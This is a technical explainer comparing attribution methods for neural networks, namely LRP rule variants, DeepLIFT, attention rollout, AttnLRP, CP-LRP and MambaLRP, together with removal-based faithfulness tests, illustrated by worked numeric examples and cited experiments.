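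The sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, returns 0.5 when its total $z$ is zero. The ratio of its output to $z$ is therefore about 50 at $z = 0.01$ and grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. In the networks with sigmoids that Ancona and colleagues tested, LRP concentrated the scores on a few inputs and failed to produce meaningful results. LRP failed in the same way with softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU that is also positive at zero.

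Where the equality holds, the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input and shares its instability. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input of the image classifier VGG-16. The basic rule's scores changed by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules they tested. Because of this instability, Samek and colleagues reserve the basic rule for simple functions, such as the last layers of an image classifier.

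### Giving positive contributions more weight

The gamma rule produces smoother scores by increasing the positive weights before it calculates the shares:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{h_j \, (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} h_{j'} \, (w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)} R_k$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 0$ this is the basic rule. As $\gamma$ grows, negative contributions matter less and less, and in the limit the result is the positive-weights rule, which ignores them:

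$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{h_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} h_{j'} w_{j'k}^+} R_k$$

In the two-input network, the weight from $h_2$ to $y$ is negative, so the positive-weights rule assigns all 5 units to $h_1$. Since $x_1$ contributed 1 to $h_1$ and $x_2$ contributed 2, $x_1$ gets 1.67 and $x_2$ gets 3.33. This reverses the earlier ranking, although the network, input and output are unchanged.

| Rule | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
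|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 2.79 | 2.01 | 4.80 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 1$ | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 2.44 | 2.56 | 5.00 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.97 | 3.03 | 5.00 |
| Positive weights | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5.00 |

The flip occurs at a $\gamma$ of about 0.21. *HiLRP* (2026), which applies LRP to transformer-based image classifiers, uses 0.25 throughout. According to that paper, a larger $\gamma$ removes noise but biases the scores toward positive evidence, and conservation can't be used to choose $\gamma$ because it holds for every value.

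Setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2, so occlusion gives a tie, and the Shapley values are 2.5 each. None of the methods based on gradients or removal ranks $x_2$ first. The positive-weights rule does because it ignores the path through $h_2$, where $x_2$ lowers the output and $x_1$ raises it. Its scores measure only how much each input contributed to the evidence in favour of the output, and two thirds of that evidence came from $x_2$. The ranking would mislead someone who wants to know how the output depends on the inputs.

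Samek and colleagues defend the preference for positive contributions on practical grounds. In an image classifier with many layers, it is often impossible to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt the output, so they prefer to credit groups of pixels that together supported it. They suggest the positive-weights rule as a default for an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no parameter to set. The rule belongs to the alpha-beta family, which scales positive and negative contributions separately.

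For typical image classifiers, however, they find its scores not selective enough and combine rules, using epsilon near the output and gamma or alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. Sarpong and Commey report that such combinations are empirically more faithful than any single rule. The gamma and positive-weights rules assume that a layer's inputs aren't negative. This is true after a ReLU but often not at the first layer, where pixel values or word vectors can be negative, so Samek and colleagues use separate rules there.

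### A reference point for every neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition attempts to derive the rules from a common principle. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by a linear function, which splits naturally into one term per input. For a deep network as a whole, a suitable reference point is hard to find. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands the relevance of each neuron separately, on the assumption that this relevance is the neuron's value times a constant, $R_k = h_k c_k$. If the reference point gives neuron $j$ the value $\tilde{h}_j$, the share that goes from $k$ to $j$ is

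$$(h_j - \tilde{h}_j) \, w_{jk} \, c_k$$

Setting all the reference values to zero gives the basic rule. For a neuron without a bias, setting them to a fraction $\epsilon / (h_k + \epsilon)$ of the actual values gives the epsilon rule. The gamma rule corresponds to a reference point fairly close to the actual values, where the neuron's ReLU is just about to switch off. Samek and colleagues argue that closer reference points produce less noise because they bring in fewer irrelevant factors. Of the alpha-beta rules, only the positive-weights rule has a derivation based on a reference point.

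Treating $c_k$ as constant is an approximation below the output layer, since it comes from relevances that depend on the input. Samek and colleagues justify it by arguing that this dependence is diluted, though still present. Gibaru and Nyiri instead derive the rules by looking for the flow of relevance that conserves the total and otherwise stays as close as possible to a reference flow. They too find that the rules differ only in the reference. Both derivations explain where the rules come from, but the user still has to choose the reference, much like the baseline in integrated gradients.

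### DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation

DeepLIFT makes this choice explicit. The user picks a baseline input and runs it through the network, which gives every neuron a reference activation. DeepLIFT then explains the difference $\Delta y$ between the actual output and the output at the baseline. In the backward pass, it replaces the slope of each non-linear function by a multiplier, the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its total:

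$$m_k = \frac{\Delta h_k}{\Delta z_k}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule. The multipliers combine along paths as slopes do in ordinary backpropagation, and each input's score is its combined multiplier times its difference from the baseline. Biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel out of the differences and get no score.

This solves the problem with two inputs when either alone is sufficient. From the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(1, 1)$, the total inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5 even though the slope at $(1, 1)$ is zero. Each input scores 0.5, as with integrated gradients.

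In the network with $y = 5$, DeepLIFT with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives $(3, 2)$ again. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline matches the basic rule when there are no biases and every non-linear function returns zero at zero, because all the reference activations are then zero. At a baseline of $(2, 0)$, the output is 4, which leaves a difference of 1 to explain, and DeepLIFT assigns −2.33 to $x_1$ and 3.33 to $x_2$. The negative score is reasonable, since $x_1$ is lower than in the baseline.

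Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients well, with much less computation, in most of their tests but not in LSTMs, whose gates multiply signals together. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, as integrated gradients do. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added the RevealCancel rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. At $(1, 3)$, RevealCancel gives each input 0.5, which matches the Shapley values.

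Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) developed guided backpropagation, a simpler change to the gradient, in *Striving for Simplicity* to visualise what an image classifier had learned. An ordinary backward pass stops at any ReLU that was inactive in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also stops at any ReLU where the signal coming back is negative. In the two-input network, the signal is 2 at $h_1$ and −1 at $h_2$. Dropping the −1 changes the result from the true gradient, $(3, 1)$, to $(2, 2)$.

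The scores no longer show that raising $x_1$ increases the output by suppressing $h_2$. As Shrikumar and colleagues note, the method can fail to highlight inputs that lower the output, and it still gives zeros when either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. It doesn't conserve relevance, so its scores aren't shares of the output.

### What conservation leaves open

Samek and colleagues calculate all the LRP scores in roughly the time of one backward pass, which allows hundreds of explanations per second. Unlike methods that need many runs, LRP doesn't require sampling noise or removing inputs. The scores can also be added up over a phrase or a region. Gibaru and Nyiri did this for 200 photographs of cats and dogs, using the positive-weights rule and a variant of it. The animal's head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as its body.

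There is some evidence that the less noisy rules also pick out better inputs. Samek and colleagues trained a network to answer questions about pictures of geometric objects, then counted how often each word was among a question's three highest-scoring words. For questions about whether two objects have the same shape, "shape" was the most frequent under both LRP and occlusion. Under gradient times input, the most frequent words were "object", "the" and "thing". The researchers judged the words by the question's topic, which tests plausibility. The agreement between LRP and occlusion is more informative because occlusion measures real changes in the output.

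Arras and colleagues consider LRP fundamentally different from gradients, because LRP divides up the logit itself, while gradients describe how the logit would respond to small changes. The distinction is useful for rules such as the positive-weights rule, but for the basic rule in a ReLU network, both descriptions apply to the same numbers.

The main objection to LRP is that conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the inputs. Bach and colleagues themselves warned that a conserving set of scores is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful. They describe a rule for linear functions that divides the output in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions. For $3x_1 - 2x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the output is 1, and this rule gives $x_1$ a score of 0.6 and $x_2$ a score of 0.4, even though $x_2$ lowers the output. Samek and colleagues list a "flat" rule, used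 to make heatmaps coarser, that splits a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs regardless of the weights. Applied at every layer of the two-input network, this rule would give each input 2.5 and still conserve the total.

Bach and colleagues also suggest that where a neuron's relevance and total are positive, a larger positive contribution should never get a smaller share. This constraint excludes some arbitrary rules, but the basic rule and the positive-weights rule both satisfy it, so we can't use it to choose between $(3, 2)$ and $(1.67, 3.33)$.

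An input can even receive relevance when the output doesn't depend on it at all, as Sarpong and Commey note for certain rules. Consider a network with three hidden neurons that computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1)$$

The last two terms always cancel, so $x_1$ never affects the output. At $(1, 1)$, the basic rule correctly gives $x_1$ a score of zero. The positive-weights rule ignores the negative term and gives 0.5 to each input, and the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ gives $x_1$ about 0.17. A single neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ has the same output as this network for every input, but all three rules would give $x_1$ a score of zero there. The gamma and positive-weights rules therefore violate implementation invariance, and a nonzero score from either doesn't prove that the output depends on that input. Some rules that favour positive contributions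 are also nearly insensitive to a network's later layers.

Samek and colleagues propose trying several rules and keeping the one that scores best on an objective measure of quality, which works if the task has such a measure. Arras and colleagues criticise integrated gradients and SmoothGrad because nobody can tune their settings when the right answer is unknown. The same criticism applies to $\epsilon$, $\gamma$ and the choice of rule for each layer.

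## Relevance rules for gates, attention and recurrence

The rules so far apply to neurons that add up their inputs after multiplying them by fixed weights. Sequence networks also multiply two signals that both depend on the network's input. LSTMs multiply memories by gates, and transformers multiply vectors by attention weights. Either factor could count as the weight and the other as the input, so the basic rule doesn't determine which one should get the relevance.

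Assigning a product's full relevance to both factors doubles the total. If $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the output $ab$ is 6. Treating $b$ as the weight assigns all 6 to $a$, and treating $a$ as the weight assigns all 6 to $b$, for a total of 12. Gradient times input has the same problem, because the gradient is $(3, 2)$ and each factor again scores 6. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the epsilon rule violates conservation when applied to both factors in attention.

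Transformers contain two more operations that the basic rule can't handle. Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its own size, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Most of the newer rules treat some part of these operations as constant, and they differ mainly in which part.

### Gates in an LSTM

A rule for LSTMs from 2017 gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. If a gate $a$ multiplies a signal $s$ to give $z = as$, then

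$$R_s = R_z, \qquad R_a = 0$$

Arras and colleagues call this the signal-take-all rule. In the cell state update, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, the old memory $c_{t-1}$ and the new content $g_t$ are the signals. For each entry of the cell state, the relevance therefore splits into

$$R_{c_{t-1}} = \frac{f_t \, c_{t-1}}{c_t} R_{c_t}, \qquad R_{g_t} = \frac{i_t \, g_t}{c_t} R_{c_t}$$

Suppose the old memory is 2, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the new content 0.4. The new memory is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2, so 90% of its relevance goes back to earlier tokens and 10% to the current one. With a forget gate of 0.1, the new memory would be 0.2 + 0.2 and the split would be even. The gate values determine the split, even though the gates receive no relevance.

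A token therefore receives relevance for what it writes into the memory but not for opening or closing a gate. An LSTM that rates film reviews might handle "not" only by closing the gate through which "good" would enter the memory. "Not" would then score zero, although the rating depends on it.

### Attention weights and rollout

From the vector at each position, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value. The score for position $j$ attending to position $i$ is the product of $j$'s query and $i$'s key, scaled by the vectors' length $d$. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the output is a weighted sum of the values:

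$$Z_{ji} = \frac{Q_j \cdot K_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{e^{Z_{ji}}}{\sum_k e^{Z_{jk}}}, \qquad O_j = \sum_i A_{ji} V_i$$

The weights $A_{ji}$ are hard to interpret as attribution scores for individual words, because each layer has several attention heads with separate weights, and the later layers attend to vectors that already mix information from several words. The weights are still convenient, since they require no extra computation and add up to 1 for each position.

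Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, traces this mixing back to the input. It averages the weights of all heads in layer $k$ to get a matrix $\bar{A}_k$. It then adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, which copies each position's vector past the attention block, and multiplies the matrices layer by layer:

$$M_k = (I + \bar{A}_k) \, M_{k-1}, \qquad M_0 = I$$

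If the attention weight from "the" to "keys" is 0.5 in the first layer and the weight from "cabinet" to "the" is 0.4 in the second, this route adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the score of "keys" at the position of "cabinet".

Both approaches leave out the value vectors, although a position with a weight of 0.98 contributes nothing if its value vector is zero. They also leave out the feed-forward layers that follow each attention block, and they give the same numbers whether we want to explain "are" or "is". Because the weights are never negative, neither approach can show that a word counted against the output.

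*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged the use of attention weights as explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the reply as clarifying when the weights can be informative. It also cites a finding that transformers perform surprisingly well when fixed patterns replace the learned attention, which suggests that much of their performance comes from the values and later layers.

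Rollout has done badly in tests on text. Achtibat and colleagues replaced input tokens of the language model Llama 2 in order of their scores, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the gap between the outputs. A random order scores about 0. Rollout scored −0.64 on film reviews and −3.49 on Wikipedia text, both worse than random. A later version multiplies the attention weights by their gradients and keeps only positive products, which ties the result to a particular output. It scored 1.61 on the reviews and 9.79 on Wikipedia.

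### Holding attention and normalisation fixed

In 2022, Ali and colleagues extended the LSTM rule to transformers. They treat the attention weights as the gate and the values as the signal, so for each entry of the vectors,

$$R_{V_i} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_i}{O_j} R_{O_j}, \qquad R_{A_{ji}} = 0$$

When the attention weights are held constant, the output is a linear function of the values, and the basic rule conserves relevance. Unlike rollout, the method accounts for the values and the chosen output.

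Normalisation needs a separate solution. Llama models divide each entry of a vector by the vector's root mean square, $y_j = x_j / r(x)$, and then multiply it by a learned weight. Ignoring that weight, the input $(3, 4)$ has $r = 3.54$ and $y_1 = 0.85$. Doubling the whole vector would leave $y_1$ unchanged, so the gradient-times-input scores must add up to zero. They are 0.54 and −0.54. Ali and colleagues showed that, in a similar kind of normalisation, a propagation rule based on this gradient would assign over 99% of the relevance to a bias term. They therefore treat $r$ as a constant, which passes relevance straight through:

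$$R_{x_j} = R_{y_j}$$

In the example, $x_1$ gets all of $y_1$'s relevance and $x_2$ gets none, so the scores no longer show that raising $x_2$ would lower $y_1$ by increasing $r$. Achtibat and colleagues nevertheless kept this rule, which they derive from deep Taylor decomposition with zero as the reference point.

Ali and colleagues' method, now usually called CP-LRP ("conservative propagation"), replaced several less stable methods. Some earlier versions of LRP passed relevance through softmax unchanged, while another divided the bias's share of the relevance equally among the scores. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both approaches on a question about a Wikipedia article, the relevance reached magnitudes of $10^{15}$ and the heatmaps looked like random noise. Arras and colleagues report that CP-LRP also did better than several attention-based methods and gradient times input in Ali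 and colleagues' tests.

ALTI-Logit (Ferrando et al., 2023) holds the same two quantities fixed but starts from the residual connections. Residual connections copy vectors forward, so the final vector at the last position is a sum of what each block added to it. Multiplying each addition by the output weights of the predicted word gives that block's contribution to the logit. ALTI-Logit then divides the contributions of the attention blocks among the positions they took input from. To trace those positions back to input tokens, it multiplies matrices across layers as rollout does, but the matrices contain contributions instead of attention weights.

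The method doesn't divide up the contributions of the feed-forward blocks. If $F_l$ is the contribution of the feed-forward block in layer $l$, then, ignoring biases,

$$\sum_t R_t + \sum_l F_l = \text{logit}$$

If the feed-forward blocks contribute 3 units of a logit of 5, the token scores add up to only 2. Arras and colleagues report that ALTI-Logit outperformed gradient methods, removal and rollout in earlier comparisons. They adapted it to Llama models and compared it with both versions of LRP on subject-verb agreement.

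### A token that chooses where to look

The following constructed example shows what can go wrong when attention is held fixed. One attention head reads two positions with the values 1 and −1. A third token, the selector, carries a number $q$ and sets the two attention scores to $q$ and $-q$. The selector contributes no value of its own. The output is

$$O = \frac{e^q - e^{-q}}{e^q + e^{-q}} = \tanh(q)$$

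At $q = 2$, the attention weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the output is 0.964. Changing $q$ to −2 swaps the weights and changes the output to −0.964. With attention held fixed at $q = 2$, the first value gets a relevance of 0.982 and the second gets −0.018. These scores add up exactly to the output, but the selector gets zero relevance even though it determines the output's sign.

Something similar could happen when a language model answers a question. Achtibat and colleagues give a model an article about Mount Everest and ask, "How high did they climb in 1922?" If the year only directed attention to the right height, a rule that holds the attention weights fixed would assign all the relevance to the height and none to the year.

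### AttnLRP's equal split

AttnLRP avoids an automatic zero by dividing the relevance of a product equally between its factors:

$$ab = z: \qquad R_a = R_b = \tfrac{1}{2} R_z$$

These are also the Shapley values of the two factors with a baseline of zero, because either factor adds nothing when it comes first and the whole product when it comes second. For attention, Achtibat and colleagues first divide the output's relevance among the terms of the weighted sum, then split each term in half. Leaving out the small stabilising constant, and summing over the entries $p$ of the value vectors, the attention weight gets

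$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2 \, O_{jp}} R_{O_{jp}}$$

The values get the other half. The next step passes the relevance of the attention weights back through softmax. For one position's scores $z_i$ and weights $A_i$, the rule is

$$R_{z_i} = z_i \Bigl( R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_k R_{A_k} \Bigr)$$

This is a linear approximation of softmax at the actual scores. Its bias term absorbs part of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues justify including it by noting that softmax gives nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. The relevance of each score is then split equally again, this time between the query and the key.

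In the selector example, the output of 0.964 gives 0.482 to the values and 0.482 to the attention weights. The individual weights get 0.491 and −0.009. Applying the softmax rule to the first score gives

$$2 \, (0.491 - 0.982 \times 0.482) \approx 0.035$$

The second score also gets about 0.035. Together the two scores receive 0.071, and the bias absorbs the other 0.411. If a fixed linear layer turns $q$ into the two scores, $q$ gets the full 0.071. If the scores are products of a query and keys, the relevance is split equally again between the query and the keys, which leaves the query with 0.035.

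The table compares this with other methods, using the version with a linear layer and a baseline of zero where the method needs one.

| Method | Selector | Both values together |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with attention held fixed | 0 | 0.96 |
| AttnLRP | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Gradient times input | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Shapley values | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.96 | 0.96 |

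The equal split initially gives the attention weights the same 0.48 that Shapley values give the selector. Most of this is lost in softmax because it is nearly saturated at $q = 2$, where a small change in the scores hardly changes the weights. The selector's share of the output falls as the choice becomes more decisive, from 43% at $q = 0.5$ to 7% at $q = 2$ and 0.3% at $q = 4$.

Achtibat and colleagues discuss saturation and note that relevance can still flow through the values. The output therefore keeps some explanation, but the selecting token gets no relevance for its role in the selection. In a real transformer, that token may also contribute through its own value or through other heads, so its total score may not be small. Still, a low score under either rule is weak evidence that a token doesn't matter. Replacing the token and running the network again is a more direct check.

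### Evidence for and against the equal split

In the token-replacement test described above, AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on Llama 2, scoring 2.50 against 1.72 on film reviews and 10.93 against 7.85 on Wikipedia text. The version of rollout that uses gradients also beat CP-LRP on Wikipedia, with 9.79.

Achtibat and colleagues also checked how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer to a question about a text. For Mixtral, a language model that uses additional softmax functions to choose between subnetworks, the rate was 96% with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. For Flan-T5, which has only standard attention, it was 94% and 91%. They acknowledge that this test assumes the model relies only on the tokens in the correct answer. The large difference for Mixtral fits their argument that AttnLRP's new rules matter most in networks with many non-linear operations.

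On images, AttnLRP scored 6.19 in the replacement test and the original CP-LRP scored 2.53. But CP-LRP reached 6.06 with the gamma rule in its linear layers, so the rule for attention accounted for very little of the improvement.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the network. Achtibat and colleagues used it to find a neuron associated with cold places and another associated with sweets in the small language model Phi-1.5. After they switched off the first and amplified the second, the model continued "Ice bears live in the" with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This single example shows that changing the two neurons together can change the output, but it doesn't test whether their relevance scores were the right size.

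You and colleagues, who did not develop either method, reached a less favourable conclusion about AttnLRP. They calculated how closely its scores for BERT, an older transformer, correlated with occlusion scores for single tokens:

| Method | Single sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

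CP-LRP agreed much better with occlusion on sentences and about equally well on full reviews, even though it ignores the selection of tokens, which occlusion captures. You et al. blame errors in the softmax rule. When attention is almost even across positions, the rule can spread relevance over tokens that hardly matter, and its linear approximation can miss the effect of removing a token completely. Stopping relevance from flowing through softmax helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's treatment of products could be more useful in the earlier ones.

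Agreement with occlusion isn't a decisive test, though. When You and colleagues removed many tokens from full reviews in order of their attribution scores, CP-LRP achieved 6.75, AttnLRP 6.36 and occlusion itself only 3.14. One possible reason is redundancy among the words of a review, which occluding one token at a time misses. In the same removal test on single sentences, AttnLRP was slightly ahead of CP-LRP, with 0.83 against 0.79.

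You et al. also show that the relevances from the equal split depend on how the multiplications are grouped. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. Computing $(x_1 x_2) x_3$ gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, but $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ gives 12, 6 and 6. A single three-way split would give each input 8. The rule therefore violates implementation invariance.

To test whether this matters on real data, they built two image classifiers with the same weights and a simplified attention without softmax, which let each classifier do the multiplications in a different order. The two networks computed the same function, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Standard attention applies softmax between the two products, so they can't be regrouped this way. Still, the example shows that an input's share of relevance can depend on how many products that relevance passes through,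 not just on the input's effect on the output.

### Relevance for positions

Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so transformers need added information about positions. Some add a position vector $P_i$ to the word vector $E_i$ at the input. Others, including Llama, use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between words. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers assign no relevance to positions.

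For position vectors at the input, they apply the epsilon rule to the sum. If $R_i$ is the relevance of the combined vector, the position's share, calculated entry by entry, is

$$R_{P_i} = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon} R_i$$

If an entry of 1.0 consists of 0.7 from the position and 0.3 from the word, 70% of its relevance belongs to the position. The word gets the rest, apart from the small amount that $\epsilon$ absorbs. Ignoring the position's share violates conservation.

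For rotary encoding, Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as a factor in a product and apply AttnLRP's equal split. The rotation at each position gets half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key:

$$R_{\text{rotation}} = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\tilde{Q}_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\tilde{K}_i}$$

This works only if relevance reaches the attention scores, so it can't be combined with fixed attention. To get one number per token, the method adds the word's relevance to the relevance of its position in every layer, but counts only positive contributions. The final scores therefore needn't add up to the logit, even though the propagation rules preserve that total.

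For a Llama 2 model trained to classify film reviews, Bakish and colleagues' method reduced one error measure in a token-removal test from 7.63 with AttnLRP to 6.52. They also claim a 51% improvement for a smaller Llama model, but in their results, that figure is for positional relevance alone, which reduces the error from 8.07 to 3.92. The full method reduces it to 4.92, a 39% improvement. In another version of the test, the full method's error is slightly higher than AttnLRP's, at 4.08 against 4.03.

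An ablation suggests that the gain depends heavily on how the method combines the relevance of positions with the rest, and not just on adding positions. When Bakish and colleagues removed the step that keeps positional contributions separate by layer and counts only the positive ones, the method did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures for the larger model. The relevance of positions does carry some information, since it did almost as well on its own as AttnLRP.

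### State space models

In selective state space models such as Mamba, the matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ that update and read the memory depend on the current token. MambaLRP, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats these matrices as constants when it passes relevance backward. The update is then linear, and within a single such layer the basic rule gives an earlier input $x_j$ a relevance of

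$$R_j = C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j x_j$$

for an output with one entry. This is the direct path from the token to the output. If the memory starts at zero, these scores add up to the output exactly.

The rule has the same limitation as fixed attention. Suppose the first token writes 1 into the memory, and the second writes nothing and sets $A_2$ to 1 instead of 0. The output is 1 only because the second token preserved the memory, but the rule assigns all the relevance to the first. Mamba blocks also multiply their output by a separate gating signal, and MambaLRP splits the relevance equally between these two factors.

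In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) used MambaLRP on image classifiers and compared its heatmaps with recordings of where people looked. The two agreed well on medical images but less on natural images. This comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

All these methods require rules for each type of operation, so new architectures often need new software. Arras and colleagues simplified AttnLRP by implementing it as a modified form of gradient times input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of elementary operations that software records to calculate gradients. Architectures then don't need separate implementations, but each operation still needs a rule for distributing relevance.

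## Testing scores by removing inputs

If an attribution method has found the inputs that a network relies on, removing those inputs should change the output more than removing others. Most tests of faithfulness rest on this idea, including those that compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP. In a typical test, researchers rank the inputs by score, remove them in that order and record the output after each removal. The area under the resulting curve summarizes the results in a single number.

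### Two rankings of the same inputs

Take a network with four inputs, in which the first two form the redundant pair from the earlier example:

$$f = 7\,\bigl[1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)\bigr] + 2x_3 + x_4$$

At $(1,1,1,1)$ the output is 10, of which the pair contributes 7 as long as either member is present. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give scores of 3.5, 3.5, 2 and 1, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ come first. Occlusion gives 0, 0, 2 and 1, so $x_3$ comes first. Setting the inputs to zero in each order gives these outputs:

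| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | Four | Mean after a removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ (integrated gradients) | 10 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| $x_3, x_4, x_1, x_2$ (occlusion) | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 5.5 |

The mean in the last column is a simple version of the area under the curve. A lower mean is better because removing important inputs should make the output fall quickly. Integrated gradients perform best overall, but occlusion performs better after one removal.

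Ancona and colleagues found a real case of this with a handwritten zero. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest had more effect at first, but after about 20 removals, following integrated gradients' ranking had more effect. They conclude that occlusion is better at describing each pixel in isolation and integrated gradients at describing many pixels together.

This test is called deletion, or pixel flipping when it is applied to an image one pixel at a time. It can also start with the inputs that have the lowest scores. If those scores are negative and correct, removing the inputs should raise the output.

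Insertion starts with all inputs removed and adds the highest-ranked ones back first, so a larger area is better. In the example, the integrated-gradients order gives 7, 7, 9 and 10, with a mean of 8.25, and the occlusion order has a mean of 6.25. The best order for insertion is $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$, with a mean of 9, because $x_2$ adds nothing once $x_1$ is present. But this order has a deletion mean of 6.25, which is worse than occlusion's. No ranking of these four inputs is best on both tests.

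Real methods can differ just as much between deletion and insertion. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) compared eleven existing methods on 3,000 photographs. For the image classifier VGG16, integrated gradients had the best deletion score, 0.039, but the worst insertion score, 0.098, compared with a best of 0.487.

### Sets of words and sizes of scores

For text, it is common to test one set of top-ranked words instead of a whole curve. The ERASER benchmark of 2020 established two measures. If $r$ is the top-ranked set, such as the top 20% of the tokens, then

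$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone})$$

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the set greatly lowers the output, and the sufficiency value is small when the set alone preserves most of the output. A set can do well on one measure and fail the other. In the four-input network, $x_1$ alone preserves 7 of the 10 units, yet its comprehensiveness is 0 because $x_2$ can replace it.

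All of these tests use the order of the scores and ignore their sizes. Ancona and colleagues proposed sensitivity-$n$ to test the sizes too. Scores satisfy it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ inputs,

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } S \text{ removed})$$

Completeness is the case where $S$ contains all the inputs, and occlusion satisfies the case $n = 1$ by construction. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they studied satisfies the condition for every $n$ unless the network behaves linearly. The redundant pair shows why, because both scores would have to be 0 for $n = 1$ but add up to 7 for $n = 2$.

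To measure how close the methods came, they drew 100 random sets of each size and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the actual change in output from removing each set, averaged over a thousand inputs. Occlusion's correlation fell as the sets grew in every experiment. For a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods had nearly perfect correlations at almost every size, which suggests that each word contributed independently of its context.

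| Test | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| Deletion, pixel flipping | How quickly the output falls when the top-ranked inputs go first |
| Insertion | How quickly the output recovers when they return first |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether the output needs the top-ranked set |
| Sufficiency | Whether the top-ranked set is enough |
| Sensitivity-$n$ | Whether the scores predict the effect of removing any $n$ inputs |
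| Remove and retrain (ROAR) | Whether a new network can manage without the top-ranked inputs |

### When the shortened input is strange

The main problem with these tests is that a network trained on whole photographs or sentences may have had no training examples like a photograph full of holes. The output may fall because information is missing or because the input is now unlike the training data, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

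*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) illustrates this with the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". A model scores the review 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty text 0.50. An attribution method ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest. With all other words deleted, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50)$, or 79%, of the signal. If random words from other reviews replace the other words instead, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score is 0.61 and the two words preserve only 39%.

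The choice of replacement can also determine which attribution method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using an image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. They replaced pixels in eleven ways, including with zeros, average values, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a particular method.

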